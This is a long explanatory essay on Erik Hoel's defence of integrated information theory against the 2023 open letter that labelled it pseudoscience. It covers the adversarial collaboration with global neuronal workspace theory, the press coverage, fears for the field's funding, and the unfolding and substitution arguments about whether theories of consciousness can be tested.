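# Erik Hoel on the 2023 letter that called integrated information theory pseudoscience

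## What was the 2023 dispute, and where did Hoel stand in it?

Integrated information theory (IIT) is a theory of what consciousness is and which things have it. Giulio Tononi, a neuroscientist and psychiatrist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, first proposed it in 2004, and it is now one of the most discussed theories in its field. In September 2023, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling it pseudoscience. A day later Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist and essayist who did his PhD under Tononi, published a point-by-point reply, *Ambitious theories of consciousness are not "scientific misinformation"*, in his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective. Hoel was an unusual defender because he had already written a paper and a book on the theory's limits. He defended IIT's standing as science but left open whether it is true.

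### IIT and its main rival

Tononi began with experience, whereas most theories of consciousness begin with the brain and look for activity that goes along with experience. Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023) lists the five features he takes every experience to have: it belongs to the one who has it, it has structure, it is rich in information, it forms a whole that does not reduce to its components, and it excludes other experiences. He then worked out what a physical system would need to be like to have those features, and expressed this mathematically.

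The theory's central quantity is integrated information, or Φ (the Greek letter phi). Roughly, to calculate it, one takes a set of parts that act on one another, such as neurons or logic gates, and works out how tightly their current state constrains what they were doing a moment ago and what they will do next. One then repeats the calculation with the set cut into pieces that no longer influence each other. Φ is the amount of constraint lost under the cut that loses the least.

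A camera sensor with a million light detectors takes in a lot of information, but no detector affects any other, so separating them loses nothing and Φ is zero. If two parts affect each other, separating them always loses something. According to IIT, a system with zero Φ is not conscious, and a system with more Φ is more conscious. When systems overlap, only the one with the highest Φ is conscious. Tononi and his colleagues expect that system to be towards the back of the human brain, in a "hot zone" of sensory areas whose neurons connect in something like a grid.

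Nothing in this recipe is specific to brains. As Hoel describes it in The Intrinsic Perspective, one can apply the theory to anything, including a laptop, an alien's brain or the sun, to determine whether it is conscious, how much, and with what contents. This works only in principle, because the number of possible cuts grows so fast that nobody can calculate Φ exactly for a brain. The same generality produces the theory's oddest result, that an idle grid of logic gates can count as conscious while computing nothing.

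Global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT) ties consciousness to one of the brain's functions, broadcasting information widely for use in decisions and learning. The brain handles most information unconsciously, but a small part gets through a bottleneck into a "workspace" that broadcasts it, and a person is conscious of that part. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed the idea in 1988, and the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene developed it into a neural theory in which the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, has a leading role.

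### The adversarial collaboration

The letter grew out of an attempt to test these two theories against each other. In March 2018 the Templeton World Charity Foundation, a research funder, brought Tononi, Dehaene and a dozen others to a workshop in Seattle to plan an adversarial collaboration. In such a study, supporters of rival theories design the research together and state in advance which results would count against each theory. Three psychologists who supported neither theory, Lucia Melloni, Liad Mudrik and Michael Pitts, led the project. Hakwan Lau, who advocates a third kind of theory, called "higher-order", also attended. The group could not find predictions that would distinguish higher-order theories from GNWT, so it left those theories for another study. Lau later helped draft the letter.

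Hoel overstated the collaboration's funding when he wrote that Templeton had funded it "to the tune of 20 million dollars". Templeton World Charity Foundation's page *Accelerating Research on Consciousness* gives $20 million as the commitment for a whole initiative of up to five large projects. Reardon (2019), in *'Outlandish' competition seeks the brain's source of consciousness*, put the planned cost of the IIT–GNWT experiments at $5 million. Hoel's argument doesn't depend on the figure, which he gave in passing while guessing who had written the press release.

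Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023), including Dehaene and Tononi, published the design that February, before the results were public, in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*. By then, laboratories with no stake in either theory had begun the testing. They gave 256 people the same task: 120 in an fMRI scanner, which tracks blood flow, 102 under magnetoencephalography (MEG), which picks up the brain's magnetic fields, and 34 epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their brains. Everyone watched faces, objects, letters and letter-like nonsense shapes appear for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and pressed a button on seeing one of two targets. The pictures were all easy to see. The researchers wanted to follow an experience for as long as it lasted, with as little other mental activity as possible.

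They announced the first results in New York on 23 June 2023, before an audience of more than 800, according to The New York Times (2023). The event was staged like a sports final, with red and green marks on a giant screen, and IIT finished with more green. Melanie Boly, a neurologist on Tononi's side, told the audience that the results bore out IIT's overall claim about the back of the brain. Dehaene said he was happy too. The project leaders insisted that nobody had won, and Quanta Magazine reported the event that way.

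The full paper took almost two more years. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) appeared in *Nature* on 30 April 2025 and covers three predictions.

One concerned where the brain holds the content of an experience. IIT's supporters expected to find it most clearly at the back of the brain, with the prefrontal cortex adding nothing, while GNWT's supporters expected to find it in the prefrontal cortex as well. The team trained software to tell from brain activity whether someone was looking at a face or an object. With data from implanted electrodes, it was right more than 95% of the time using the back of the brain and about 70% of the time using the prefrontal cortex, compared with 50% for guessing. Both camps could accept that. The software could also tell which way a face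 was pointing from the back of the brain, with about 95% accuracy, but not from the prefrontal electrodes. With MEG data from the prefrontal cortex, it was right 35% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, and even that difference may have been signal leaking from elsewhere. The participants could plainly see which way the faces pointed, so this was a poor result for GNWT, which holds that the prefrontal cortex helps to broadcast whatever is conscious.

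On timing, IIT's supporters predicted activity at the back of the brain for as long as a picture stayed on screen. Dehaene's side predicted two short bursts at the front, one when the picture appeared and one when it vanished. Only 25 of the 657 electrodes at the back tracked the picture's duration, but that met the standard the two sides had agreed on. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed both bursts in the planned analysis. Many of them responded when a picture appeared, so the method could have detected a second burst. Ferrante and colleagues treat the missing second burst as the most serious problem for GNWT. The results also counted against IIT, because information about a face's direction faded from the back of the brain after half a second, even when the face was still on screen.

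IIT did worst on the last prediction, which was about connections. Its supporters expected the areas that specialise in faces and objects to stay in high-frequency synchrony with the earliest visual areas throughout the experience. The team found brief, low-frequency synchrony, most of which was the brain's immediate reaction to the picture. Only 12 electrodes were in those early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex, which may explain part of the failure. GNWT's supporters had predicted a short-lived link between the specialised areas and the prefrontal cortex. The measure chosen in advance did not support this, but another that the team tried afterwards did.

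Three years after the New York event, *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) reports that neither theory's central prediction "survived intact", which seems fair. Ferrante and colleagues also acknowledge a limit that matters a good deal for the letter: they tested each theory's account of where and how the brain produces consciousness, and the mathematical core of either theory is hard to test directly. Tononi could therefore give up the hot zone and keep Φ.

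### The letter

"The Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness as Pseudoscience", a preprint a few paragraphs long, went online on 15 September 2023. Ten researchers drafted it, including Lau, Joseph LeDoux, Stephen Fleming, Melvyn Goodale and Adrian Owen. The 124 signatories included the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Patricia Churchland, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, and Baars, whose idea became GNWT. According to The New York Times (2025), Lau had also reviewed the study's manuscript for *Nature*, giving it a negative report in July 2023 and posting the report online in August, a month before the letter.

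The signatories first complained that news coverage of the June event had celebrated IIT as a "leading" and empirically tested theory, and that this message had reached journalists before the preprint was available or anyone had reviewed it. Hoel disputes their account of the coverage. The signatories also granted that the experiments seemed skilful, but objected that they tested "idiosyncratic predictions made by certain theorists" with no real logical connection to the theory's core. What Ferrante and colleagues later conceded about the mathematical core partly supports this objection, though the concession also applies to GNWT.

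The evidence is against the letter's signatories on whether IIT is a "leading" theory. In The Conversation, the philosopher Tim Bayne, a critic of IIT, cited a survey from 2018 and 2019 in which almost half of the consciousness scientists who responded called the theory probably or definitely promising.

The signatories then said that IIT implies idle logic gates can be conscious, perhaps more so than people. They said it also implies that brain organoids (lumps of human brain tissue grown in a dish) and very early fetuses are probably conscious, and on some readings plants too. The signatories misread the paper they cited for the claim about fetuses. Bayne, who co-wrote that paper, says it argues that no major theory, including IIT, puts the start of consciousness before 26 weeks of gestation.

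The signatories feel that IIT should be labelled pseudoscience until "the theory as a whole" is empirically testable, not just "hand-picked auxiliary components" that many other theories share. They do not define pseudoscience. A few days later, in a *Nature* news report that Scientific American reprinted as *Prominent Consciousness Theory Is Slammed as Bogus Science* (2023), Lau defined it as something without much scientific support that "masquerades" as well established. His complaint differs from the letter's, because a theory can be testable and still oversold. IIT's promoters could answer Lau by claiming less for the theory, but that would not make it testable. The drafters' later work focused on testability. In *What Makes a Theory of Consciousness Unscientific?*, IIT-Concerned, Klincewicz and Cheng (2025) argued that IIT's core claims are untestable even in principle. Hoel replies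 that the rival theories have the same problem. Two of the drafters, Goodale and Owen, have since moved some way toward his view. In *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?*, Highfield (2026) reports that they now doubt that any of the grand theories has proved useful.

Near the end of the letter, the signatories wrote that they expected proof of IIT, or even a public belief that it had been proven, to affect the care of coma patients, debates about AI sentience and its regulation, stem cell research, animal and organoid testing, and abortion. Although the letter's title calls IIT pseudoscience, they added that they were not claiming that IIT and its variants "decidedly lack intellectual merit". They ended by citing their duty to protect the public from "scientific misinformation".

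It is not obvious that public belief in IIT would lead people to treat AI as sentient. According to the theory, consciousness depends on how a system's physical parts act on one another, not on how cleverly the system behaves. Tononi has since argued in *Nature*, with fellow consciousness researchers Anil Seth and Ned Block, that silicon-based AI is unlikely ever to be conscious, however intelligent it gets. Fleming (2026) quotes their conclusion in *Unconscious by default?* and disputes part of their reasoning.

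### Hoel's position and his disclosures

Hoel did his neuroscience PhD with Tononi at Wisconsin–Madison and says he knows IIT better than most of the people who signed the letter. By September 2023 he was no longer part of the project. Near the top of his reply, he states that he gains nothing from defending the theory, does not help develop it, and has not published with Tononi, communicated with him or asked him for a recommendation letter in many years.

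His published record supports the claim to independence. In 2021 he and the mathematician Johannes Kleiner published "Falsification and consciousness", which extends one of the main technical objections to IIT to other theories. His book *The World Behind the World*, published just before the letter appeared, has several chapters on IIT's failures and limits. In the reply he says that no study has confirmed the theory. He objected to the word "pseudoscience" and feared it might return a young field to the decades when scientists treated consciousness as a disreputable subject.

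Hoel did have a smaller stake, which his disclaimer omits but his post openly mentions. The signatories had based their case on testability, a problem Hoel believed he had analysed in more technical detail than anyone else, and he noted that they had not cited him. This may partly explain the post's heated tone.

At the end of the post, Hoel makes his other disclosure, that Prophetic sponsored it. He describes Prophetic as a company researching consciousness and neurotechnology, and says that the views are his alone and that he created the content entirely himself. The company also published the post on its own blog under his name. Prophetic was a venture-backed start-up founded that same year. *Lucid dream startup says engineers can write code in their sleep* (Jones, 2023) describes it as developing a headset to induce lucid dreams, in which the sleeper knows they are dreaming. Such a company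 has an interest in consciousness research having a good reputation, but no obvious interest in whether IIT is right.

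## What did Hoel object to, and what harm did he fear?

In The Intrinsic Perspective, Hoel quoted and answered the letter passage by passage. Most of his answers needed no mathematics. He thought the signatories had misdescribed the press coverage, made an ordinary announcement sound sinister, and treated strange conclusions as a sign of bad science. He also thought the letter could hurt everyone who studies consciousness, including the signatories.

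### The press coverage

The signatories cited five news articles, from Nature, Science, The New York Times, The Economist and Nautilus. Hoel says that all five prominently reported the results as ambiguous, and that none came close to saying the experiments had confirmed IIT.

He is mostly right about this. The New York Times called the results "mixed" and reported that neither side was ready to concede. The Economist, in a passage Hoel quotes, wrote that anyone hoping for a definitive victory would be disappointed, "though IIT seemed to have won on points". Anil Seth wrote in the Nautilus article *Finding the Neural Correlates of Consciousness Is Still a Good Bet* (2023) that the core claims of each theory "were not tested at all". The signatories had complained that the media coverage missed this point.

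The coverage in Science supports Hoel less well. He quotes a passage from the printed article that calls the results "surprisingly mixed". That passage is missing from the first online version, *'Adversarial' search for neural basis of consciousness yields first results* (2023), which begins by reporting that three neutral judges gave a "qualified victory" to the back-of-the-brain side. Anyone who stopped after the first paragraph would have thought IIT had won. But in the second paragraph Mudrik says that the data challenged both theories, and the article later reports that the connection results favoured GNWT.

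The bigger problem is that Hoel refuted the claim that the press had said the experiments confirmed IIT, but the signatories made a weaker claim. They said the press had celebrated IIT as a "leading" and empirically tested theory, and had reported the results as partially supporting it. That is a fair description of the coverage, apart from "celebrated". Hoel acknowledges that two of the articles used "leading", though they applied it to both theories.

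He also searched the five articles for two more of the letter's words, "dominant" and "well-established", and found neither. But the letter also cites the collaboration's own preprint for those words, which Hoel does not discuss. The signatories went on to say that IIT's proponents had broadcast claims of dominance to the public "over the years". Testing that would require going through the proponents' interviews, books and talks, because five articles from one summer can't settle it.

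Hoel says he has addressed every word of the letter, but the stored version has a closing paragraph that he does not quote. It is unclear whether the signatories added this paragraph after Hoel wrote or he passed over it. Daily Nous' *The Study of Consciousness, Accusations of Pseudoscience, and Bad Publicity* (2023) quoted the letter at length a week after it went online, and the wording matches Hoel's wherever the two overlap. It also leaves out the closing paragraph, but it quoted only parts of the letter, so the omission doesn't show that the paragraph was missing then.

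Another complaint was that journalists heard the results before the preprint was available or anyone had reviewed it. Hoel replies that this happens all the time with big projects. It does, and scientists routinely present unreviewed work at conferences, but this presentation was unusual. According to Science, the evening included rock music, a rap about consciousness and the settling of a 25-year-old bet. In 1998 the neuroscientist Christof Koch, later a prominent supporter of IIT, bet the philosopher David Chalmers some wine that researchers would find the neural signature of consciousness within 25 years, and Koch lost.

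Megan Peters, a computational neuroscientist who helped write the letter, had objected in August to coverage that made the study look like a contest between only two theories. But the reporter for Quanta Magazine pointed out that the organisers had staged the event as a contest. If the coverage was misleading, the journalists had mostly followed the way the scientists presented it.

### "Misinformation", strange conclusions and politics

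Hoel objected strongly to the phrase "scientific misinformation". He wrote that people had used it for climate change denial and for the theory that Covid leaked from a laboratory, back when that theory was "banned". He called it "Machiavellian" to apply such a term to reasonable news articles.

It isn't clear that the signatories applied the phrase to the articles. It comes at the end of their argument, just after they ask for "a fair and truthful perspective on the status of the theory", and most naturally refers to exaggerated claims, by anyone, about how well the evidence supports IIT. Hoel takes it to mean the news articles in one part of his post and the theory's conclusions about fetuses in another. For an accusation this serious, the signatories should have identified a false statement and said who made it. Because they did neither, they left room for both of Hoel's readings.

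He then defends the conclusions that the signatories listed as damning. He finds it "not wild at all" to say that organoids might be conscious, because they are pieces of human brain, and he says that regulators have considered the possibility. He also says that many people can imagine an early fetus having some stream of experience. (Bayne pointed out that the paper the signatories cited on fetuses does not say what they took it to say, but Hoel doesn't raise this objection.) He calls the idea that plants are conscious unpopular but "definitely not untestable", though he doesn't describe a test.

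Hoel grants that the idle grid of logic gates is counterintuitive. He responds that IIT would give such a grid only a bare awareness of space, and that the details depend on which of the theory's four main versions one uses. This addresses what the grid would experience, but not the signatories' claim about how conscious it could be. They had written that it could be conscious "possibly even more so than humans", and Hoel does not deny this.

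He also rejects the letter's description of IIT as panpsychist. Panpsychism is the view that mind is present throughout nature, but according to IIT most things are not conscious, because among overlapping systems only the one with the highest Φ is.

Hoel is right that a strange conclusion does not make a theory pseudoscience. But the signatories also complained that nobody could check these conclusions. That complaint depends on the argument about testability, to which Hoel gives a technical reply.

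His last objection concerns the paragraph on coma patients, AI, stem cells and abortion. He asked whether the signatories really meant that a theory counts as misinformation, for political reasons, if it implies that early fetuses have some degree of consciousness. "If they aren't endorsing this, I'd like to know", he wrote. A more charitable reading is that scientists should be careful about how well supported they say IIT is, because belief in it could affect so many decisions. The signatories' words "with so much at stake", two sentences after the list, support that reading. But the signatories said these effects would follow if IIT were "either proven or perceived by the public as such". If someone proved IIT, doctors ought to change how they treat coma patients, and the public would need no protection from the theory. This was probably careless drafting, but it gave Hoel some grounds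 for suspicion.

### The fear of a second winter

Hoel worried most about the letter's effect on the field. He calls much of the twentieth century a "consciousness winter", when, as he puts it, merely talking about consciousness counted as pseudoscientific bunk. He thinks that winter set neuroscience back decades.

He tells the history more fully in his April 2026 essay *We Consciousness Researchers Have Failed You*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective. He blames behaviourism and logical positivism for making "consciousness" a dirty word in science for half a century or more, just when the other sciences were advancing fastest. Behaviourists held that psychologists should study only behaviour that anyone can observe, and logical positivists held that a statement about the world is meaningless unless observation could confirm it. In his account, this ended only in the 1990s, when Nobel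 Prize winners such as Francis Crick and Gerald Edelman set out to make the subject acceptable again. The field's two main conferences began in the mid-1990s.

Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025) describe a similarly late start in *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness*, saying that the field became orthodox only three decades ago.

In 2023 Hoel thought that outside critics who already believed scientists should leave consciousness alone would "latch onto" the letter. He said he had privately warned several signatories about a winter brought on by professional jealousy. In Scientific American he described another possible harm, that researchers would keep their hypotheses "small and banal" so that nobody could call them pseudoscience.

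The history supports this fear less than Hoel suggests. By his own account, the first winter came from a general doctrine about what science can study, and he does not trace it to quarrels among consciousness researchers. It shows that a subject can lose its standing for decades and that regaining it is hard, but not that infighting alone can cause the loss. By 2023 the field also had laboratories, conferences and a generation of trained researchers, which would make it harder to shut down.

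In a comment on the Daily Nous article, Garret Merriam replied that science earns trust by being "ruthlessly self-critical". If the criticism of IIT was correct, he argued, keeping quiet would make the whole field less trustworthy, not more. He took no view on whether it was correct. This is a good reply to Hoel's remark about not hanging out too much dirty laundry. It has less force against Hoel's main objection, which was to a large panel of experts declaring an idea to be misinformation. Hoel had criticised IIT in public himself and said he was happy for the public to watch the debates.

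### Lau's defence

Lau defended the letter at length in a preprint. The neuroscientist Nicole Rust posted extracts from it online as *Elaboration of "leading theory of consciousness is pseudoscience"*. They include a fuller version of Lau's definition of pseudoscience, which adds that the unsupported claims must be important, with far-reaching implications, and that science must be unlikely to support them in the foreseeable future, "perhaps even in principle".

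Under this definition, calling a theory pseudoscience is partly a claim about its consequences, which helps explain the paragraph on abortion and AI. Lau considers flat-earth theory clearly wrong but "in a sense, more 'harmless'" than IIT, because major journals and newspapers do not keep presenting it to the public as a leading and well-established theory. So Hoel was partly right to suspect that IIT's consequences had counted against it. But nothing in the extracts suggests that Lau would have objected less if those consequences had favoured the other side on abortion.

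The comparison also makes the complaint about the press much broader. Lau refers to coverage in Science, Nature, The New York Times, The Economist and New Scientist "repeatedly, over many years". Hoel checked five articles from 2023, which leaves out most of that coverage.

Lau also argues that IIT owes its popularity to a few authoritative figures and to populist appeal. In Scientific American, he asked whether academics had accepted the theory first or whether "popular noise" had forced them to acknowledge it. The survey of consciousness scientists that Bayne cited counts against Lau's claim, although he could reply that publicity had swayed the respondents too. He also complains that IIT's proponents have appeared with religious leaders and with the alternative-medicine advocate Deepak Chopra. These appearances have no bearing on whether the theory is scientific, though they may be a reason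 to doubt the proponents' judgement about publicity.

A more serious charge is that IIT doesn't change in response to evidence. When the synchrony it predicted at the back of the brain did not appear, Boly suggested that the team might not have sampled enough of that region. Dehaene similarly suggested that the second burst predicted by GNWT was missing because participants' minds had wandered. If explaining away a failed prediction is a mark of pseudoscience, both theories show it.

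Not everyone signed for Lau's reasons. PAC Lab's *Statement on the IIT Letter*, by a signatory at the University of Florida, suggests that the 124 people may have had 124 different motives. The writer's first motive was concern about how some of IIT's proponents repeatedly present the theory in the popular press. That concern is easier to defend than calling the theory pseudoscience, and a letter limited to it would probably have caused much less trouble.

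### Chalmers and Mudrik

Chalmers agreed that IIT "has many problems". But he wrote, in a post that Daily Nous quotes, that calling it pseudoscience was "like dropping a nuclear bomb over a regional dispute". He thought the signatories had not supported the charge with good reasoning, and that the damage would extend far beyond IIT. He warned that policymakers who hear loudly enough that IIT is pseudoscience will often conclude that consciousness research is too.

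Lau told Scientific American that he hoped the letter would reach policymakers, funders, journal editors and young researchers, because all of them were "very easily swayed by the media narrative". This makes Chalmers's worry more plausible, since funders who are that easily swayed may not notice that the letter condemned only one theory.

Mudrik also feared for the field's reputation. She had a stake in the matter because she had co-led the study, and she stressed her respect for the signatories, some of whom were close collaborators and friends. She said consciousness research had faced scepticism from its beginning and should overcome it through excellent research rather than by calling out people and ideas in public. She also rejected the charge of pseudoscience: "Not only did we test it, we managed to falsify one of its predictions".

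### Whether the damage came

In November 2023, a former postdoctoral researcher of Koch's wrote on the Blog of the APA that only time would tell whether the attention would hurt or help IIT (*In defense of scientifically and philosophically (not politically) critiquing neurobiological theories*, 2023). Three years later, there is some evidence on that question.

IIT's opponents did not stop the research. The New York Times reported that the adversarial collaboration had run into the "sharp-elbowed conflicts" its leaders had hoped to avoid, but it appeared in *Nature* in 2025 despite Lau's negative review. Researchers have also kept testing the theory. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* (2026) describes an experiment, part of another adversarial collaboration, that tests IIT's prediction that differences in how neurons connect should distort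 a person's experience of space, even where the neurons are inactive. Seth had already mentioned a project setting IIT against one of the same rival theories in July 2023, two months before the letter, so the experiment shows that existing work continued, but not that funders are still willing to start new work on IIT.

People on the two sides were also still working together. *Unpacking the Complexities of Consciousness* (Mudrik, Boly and colleagues, 2025) brought together proponents of five theories, and Fleming, one of the letter's drafters, co-wrote it. The paper describes a field that "exhibits significant polarization". The letter can't have helped, but the camps were already publishing opposing articles in 2017.

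Hoel's explanation of the field's troubles has changed. In August 2025 he still named internal feuding as a possible cause of a new winter, but by then he was also worried about AI. In the April 2026 essay he does not mention the letter, and blames the field's slow progress on complacency and lack of money. He writes that researchers, himself included, had treated consciousness as an academic exercise in a "somewhat cushy" job, promoting pet theories and "getting jealous about funding". By his count, 5 of the 103,280 grants that the US National Institutes of Health awarded between 2007 and 2017 funded direct study of the contents of consciousness. He excludes another 12 on "states of consciousness", such as anaesthesia, because he considers them more clinical. He estimates that the five were worth at most a couple of million dollars over the decade.

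All those grants came before the letter, so the count can't be used to measure its effect, but it suggests that American public funders had little support to withdraw. Templeton's $20 million initiative was worth about ten times Hoel's estimate. A field that depends on a few private funders could suffer badly if one of them lost interest, though there is no sign that any has.

Meanwhile, public interest has grown. In the same essay, Hoel writes that consciousness is "clearly having 'a moment'". Michael Pollan's book on the subject, *A World Appears*, had spent nine weeks on The New York Times bestseller list, and people were arguing online about whether AI systems are conscious. Hoel has also become less cautious about discussing the field's problems in public. In 2023 he worried about how outside critics would use the letter, but they could just as easily use an essay in which he says that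 his whole field has failed. He would presumably answer that he was asking for more research and money and had not called anyone's theory pseudoscience.

The winter Hoel feared has not arrived, and there is no evidence that the letter reduced funding or drove researchers away. Interest in AI might have hidden a modest loss of support, so the letter's effect is hard to isolate. The other harm he described, researchers making their theories less ambitious, would be even harder to detect, because someone who decided in 2023 not to work on IIT, or to leave the bolder part of an idea out of a paper, would have left no record of it.

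## Is IIT's testability problem shared by its rivals, as Hoel says?

Hoel thought the letter contained only one argument, that IIT deserves the pseudoscience label until it is testable "as a whole". In The Intrinsic Perspective he replied that no rival meets that standard. Nobody had tested GNWT as a whole, and the adversarial collaboration had tested "overly broad caricatures" of both theories. He told Scientific American that everyone in the field has to work with imperfect brain scans, yet the signatories had treated this as a problem unique to IIT.

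Better scanners might solve that problem, but the signatories also cited technical papers describing problems that would remain even with perfect scanners. Hoel told the critics that "IIT's problems are your problems". He argues that IIT attracts such criticism because it is precise enough for a critic to apply it to one system after another until it gives an absurd result. Nobody can do this to GNWT, because nobody has said exactly what counts as a workspace. If someone did, Hoel expects that someone else would design a contraption to fit the definition, such as a ridiculously large mechanical bulletin board, and the theory would count it as "super conscious".

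IIT tries to explain more than most of its rivals do. Mudrik and colleagues, who compared five theories in 2025, note that many theories aim to explain what separates conscious from unconscious processing, and that researchers have examined less thoroughly what makes one experience different from another.

But Hoel went too far when he wrote that IIT "always gives you an answer". Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), who include Anil Seth and are fairly sympathetic to the theory, argue in *Integrated information theory* that Φ is not well defined for real physical systems and that nobody has ever computed it for one. Calculating Φ requires the probability of each possible next state given only the present state. It also requires repeating the calculation for every way of dividing the system into parts and time into steps, because IIT uses the division that gives the highest value. Under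 many divisions, the next state also depends on earlier states, so the present state alone does not determine the probabilities and the formula has no definite result. Brains have this problem under the divisions that researchers normally use.

Exact answers therefore exist only for toy systems, made of on/off units that all update at the same time and have no memory of earlier states. Critics have mostly based their technical objections on such systems, so Hoel may still be right about why IIT attracts critics. But he is wrong that the theory gives answers for real objects.

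The same problem affects the evidence from patients. Hoel mentions research on predicting who will recover from a coma, in which doctors stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse and measure how varied its electrical response is. The response is reliably less varied in deep sleep and under anaesthesia, as IIT predicts. Barrett and colleagues call this measure a proxy for Φ and object to calling it an approximation, because nobody can say how far a measurement is from a quantity that has no defined value. They add that GNWT can arguably explain the same results.

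### Panpsychism and perfect symmetry

The signatories linked IIT's untestability to its "panpsychist commitments". Hoel rejected the label, saying that IIT does not spread consciousness over the universe "like jam", a phrase from the philosopher John Searle. Barrett and colleagues, however, read IIT as dividing all of space and time among systems that each have some experience, with every piece of matter belonging to exactly one system. On their reading, a rock would not be conscious as a whole, but tiny systems inside it would be, to a minimal degree. They don't consider this a serious problem for IIT, but their reading gives the signatories better grounds for the word "panpsychist" than Hoel allowed.

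The signatories also cited a 2023 paper by Jake Hanson and Sara Walker on the non-uniqueness problem. IIT is supposed to define a single boundary around each consciousness, but in perfectly symmetric systems it yields conflicting boundaries. For example, if a set of three neighbours in a ring of identical parts has the highest Φ, the set one place further along must have the same Φ, but the theory does not allow two overlapping sets to be conscious at once.

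Hoel says that IIT researchers had known about this for a long time. His main reply is that nothing in nature is perfectly symmetric down to the atom, so ties never occur. IIT would then give a unique answer, but a difference too small to measure could decide which of two sets of neurons is conscious, and no experimenter could check the result. He also compares the ambiguity to asking where an electron is before anyone measures it. The comparison is weak, because physicists accepted that kind of indefiniteness on experimental evidence, and no experiment supports it in IIT's case. Still, many respectable theories have trouble with idealised cases, and this problem hardly makes IIT pseudoscience.

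### The unfolding argument

The more serious objection is the unfolding argument, which Adrien Doerig, Aaron Schurger, Kathryn Hess and Michael Herzog published in 2019. According to IIT, a network can have a Φ above zero if it contains feedback, meaning that signals can return to parts they have already passed through. An engineer could lay out each step of this network's activity over some period as a separate layer of units, with each layer passing signals only to the next. The "unfolded" network would usually be much larger, but it would give the same outputs for the same inputs. Its Φ would be zero, because all influence runs one way.

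Experimenters learn about a system's experience from its outputs, such as what it says or which button it presses. If the original network reports seeing a cat, so does the unfolded one, and experimenters cannot tell them apart with any task. Yet IIT implies that only one of them is conscious. Doerig and his colleagues concluded that theories like IIT are either false or outside science. In *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies*, Hanson and Walker (2020) attribute this problem to the physical process that IIT holds responsible for consciousness, which need not accompany any particular behaviour.

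IIT's supporters already accepted the underlying mathematics. Five years earlier, Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, had described two networks that behave identically, one with feedback and one without, and called the consequence "rather startling". They inferred that no test of behaviour could settle whether something is conscious. The two sides therefore disagree about whether to distrust behaviour as evidence of consciousness or to distrust the theory.

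### Kleiner and Hoel's dilemma

Hoel thought Doerig and his colleagues had found a real problem but misidentified its cause. He and Johannes Kleiner generalised the Doerig group's argument in *Falsification and consciousness* (Kleiner and Hoel, 2021), which they first posted online in 2020.

In their framework, an experiment produces a dataset belonging to a set O of possible datasets. Part of it describes the system's inner workings, for example through a brain scan, and part records its reports or behaviour. E is the set of experiences that the theory allows for. Two maps lead from one to the other:

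- pred: O → E gives the experience that the theory predicts from the inner workings.
- inf: O → E gives the experience that the experimenter infers from the reports.

A vague theory may predict a range of experiences. A dataset o falsifies the theory if inf(o) falls outside the range that pred(o) allows.

Suppose a machine looks at a red card 100 times and reports red every time. The experimenter infers from these reports that the machine experiences red, and a theory predicts the same from the machine's wiring, so prediction and inference agree on all 100 trials. An engineer then swaps in a device that behaves identically but has different wiring. It gives the same reports, so the experimenter makes the same inference. But the theory predicts from the new wiring that the device has no experience, so its prediction is now wrong on all 100 trials.

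Kleiner and Hoel's substitution argument considers swapping a system for one that gives the same reports but for which the theory predicts a different experience. They prove that such a swap exists for every possible report if the theory makes at least two incompatible predictions and the inner workings can vary freely while the reports stay the same, a condition they call independence. If both conditions hold, either the theory is already false or the experimenter's inferences are all wrong. The proof does not depend on Φ. Unfolding is one way to make the swap, and replacing a brain with a suitably programmed general-purpose computer would be another.

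A similar argument doesn't make physical theories untestable, because physicists can measure the two things independently. To test a theory of how temperature arises from moving molecules, they can measure the molecules' motion and then use a thermometer, which responds to the temperature itself. No instrument responds to experience itself. On the usual assumptions, the physical system produces both the scan and the report, regardless of what, if anything, it is experiencing.

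A theorist could avoid this problem by tying predictions to reports, for example by claiming that the machine experiences whatever it reports. This theory would be right on all 100 trials before the swap and all 100 after it. But it would also have been right if the machine had reported green, so the experimenter could have filled in the results without running the experiment. Kleiner and Hoel call this relationship strict dependency, and prove that such a theory is either already false or impossible to falsify with any conceivable data. Hoel now calls these theories trivial.

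They suggest that GNWT is "arguably" trivial on some interpretations. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (Hoel, 2026) cites Dennett, who wrote that global accessibility should not be seen as the cause of consciousness because "it is consciousness". Dennett signed the letter, so at least one signatory held a view that would make a rival theory untestable. But the version of GNWT tested in the adversarial collaboration wasn't trivial, since it predicted a second burst of activity and the absence of that burst counted against it. That version is open to the substitution argument because, like IIT, it makes predictions from brain activity.

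Kleiner and Hoel saw two possible solutions. The first, which they called lenient dependency, is that a theory's predictions and inferences might be linked loosely enough for a test to be informative but tightly enough to rule out the damaging swaps. They knew of no existing theory with this property. The second is that experience might change what happens in the physical world, which would give scientists something else to measure.

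### Objections to the dilemma

The proof assumes that experimenters must interpret a report the same way whatever system produces it. Someone could reject this assumption and test theories only on humans. Kleiner and Hoel answer that the behaviour of other animals would then not count as evidence. Even if an animal acted as if it were in pain, that would not cast doubt on a theory that predicts it feels none. Kleiner and Hoel also suspect that experimenters could change the inner workings of a human brain, perhaps with magnetic stimulation, without changing the person's reports.

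Their answer works against a strict humans-only rule, but a scientist could take a less extreme position, treating an octopus's behaviour as evidence of experience while discounting a device built to copy another system's outputs. That would protect IIT from its unfolded twin, and GNWT in the same way. But the scientist would need a principled way to decide which systems to trust, and Hoel doubts there is a clear line between an ordinary experiment and a substitution.

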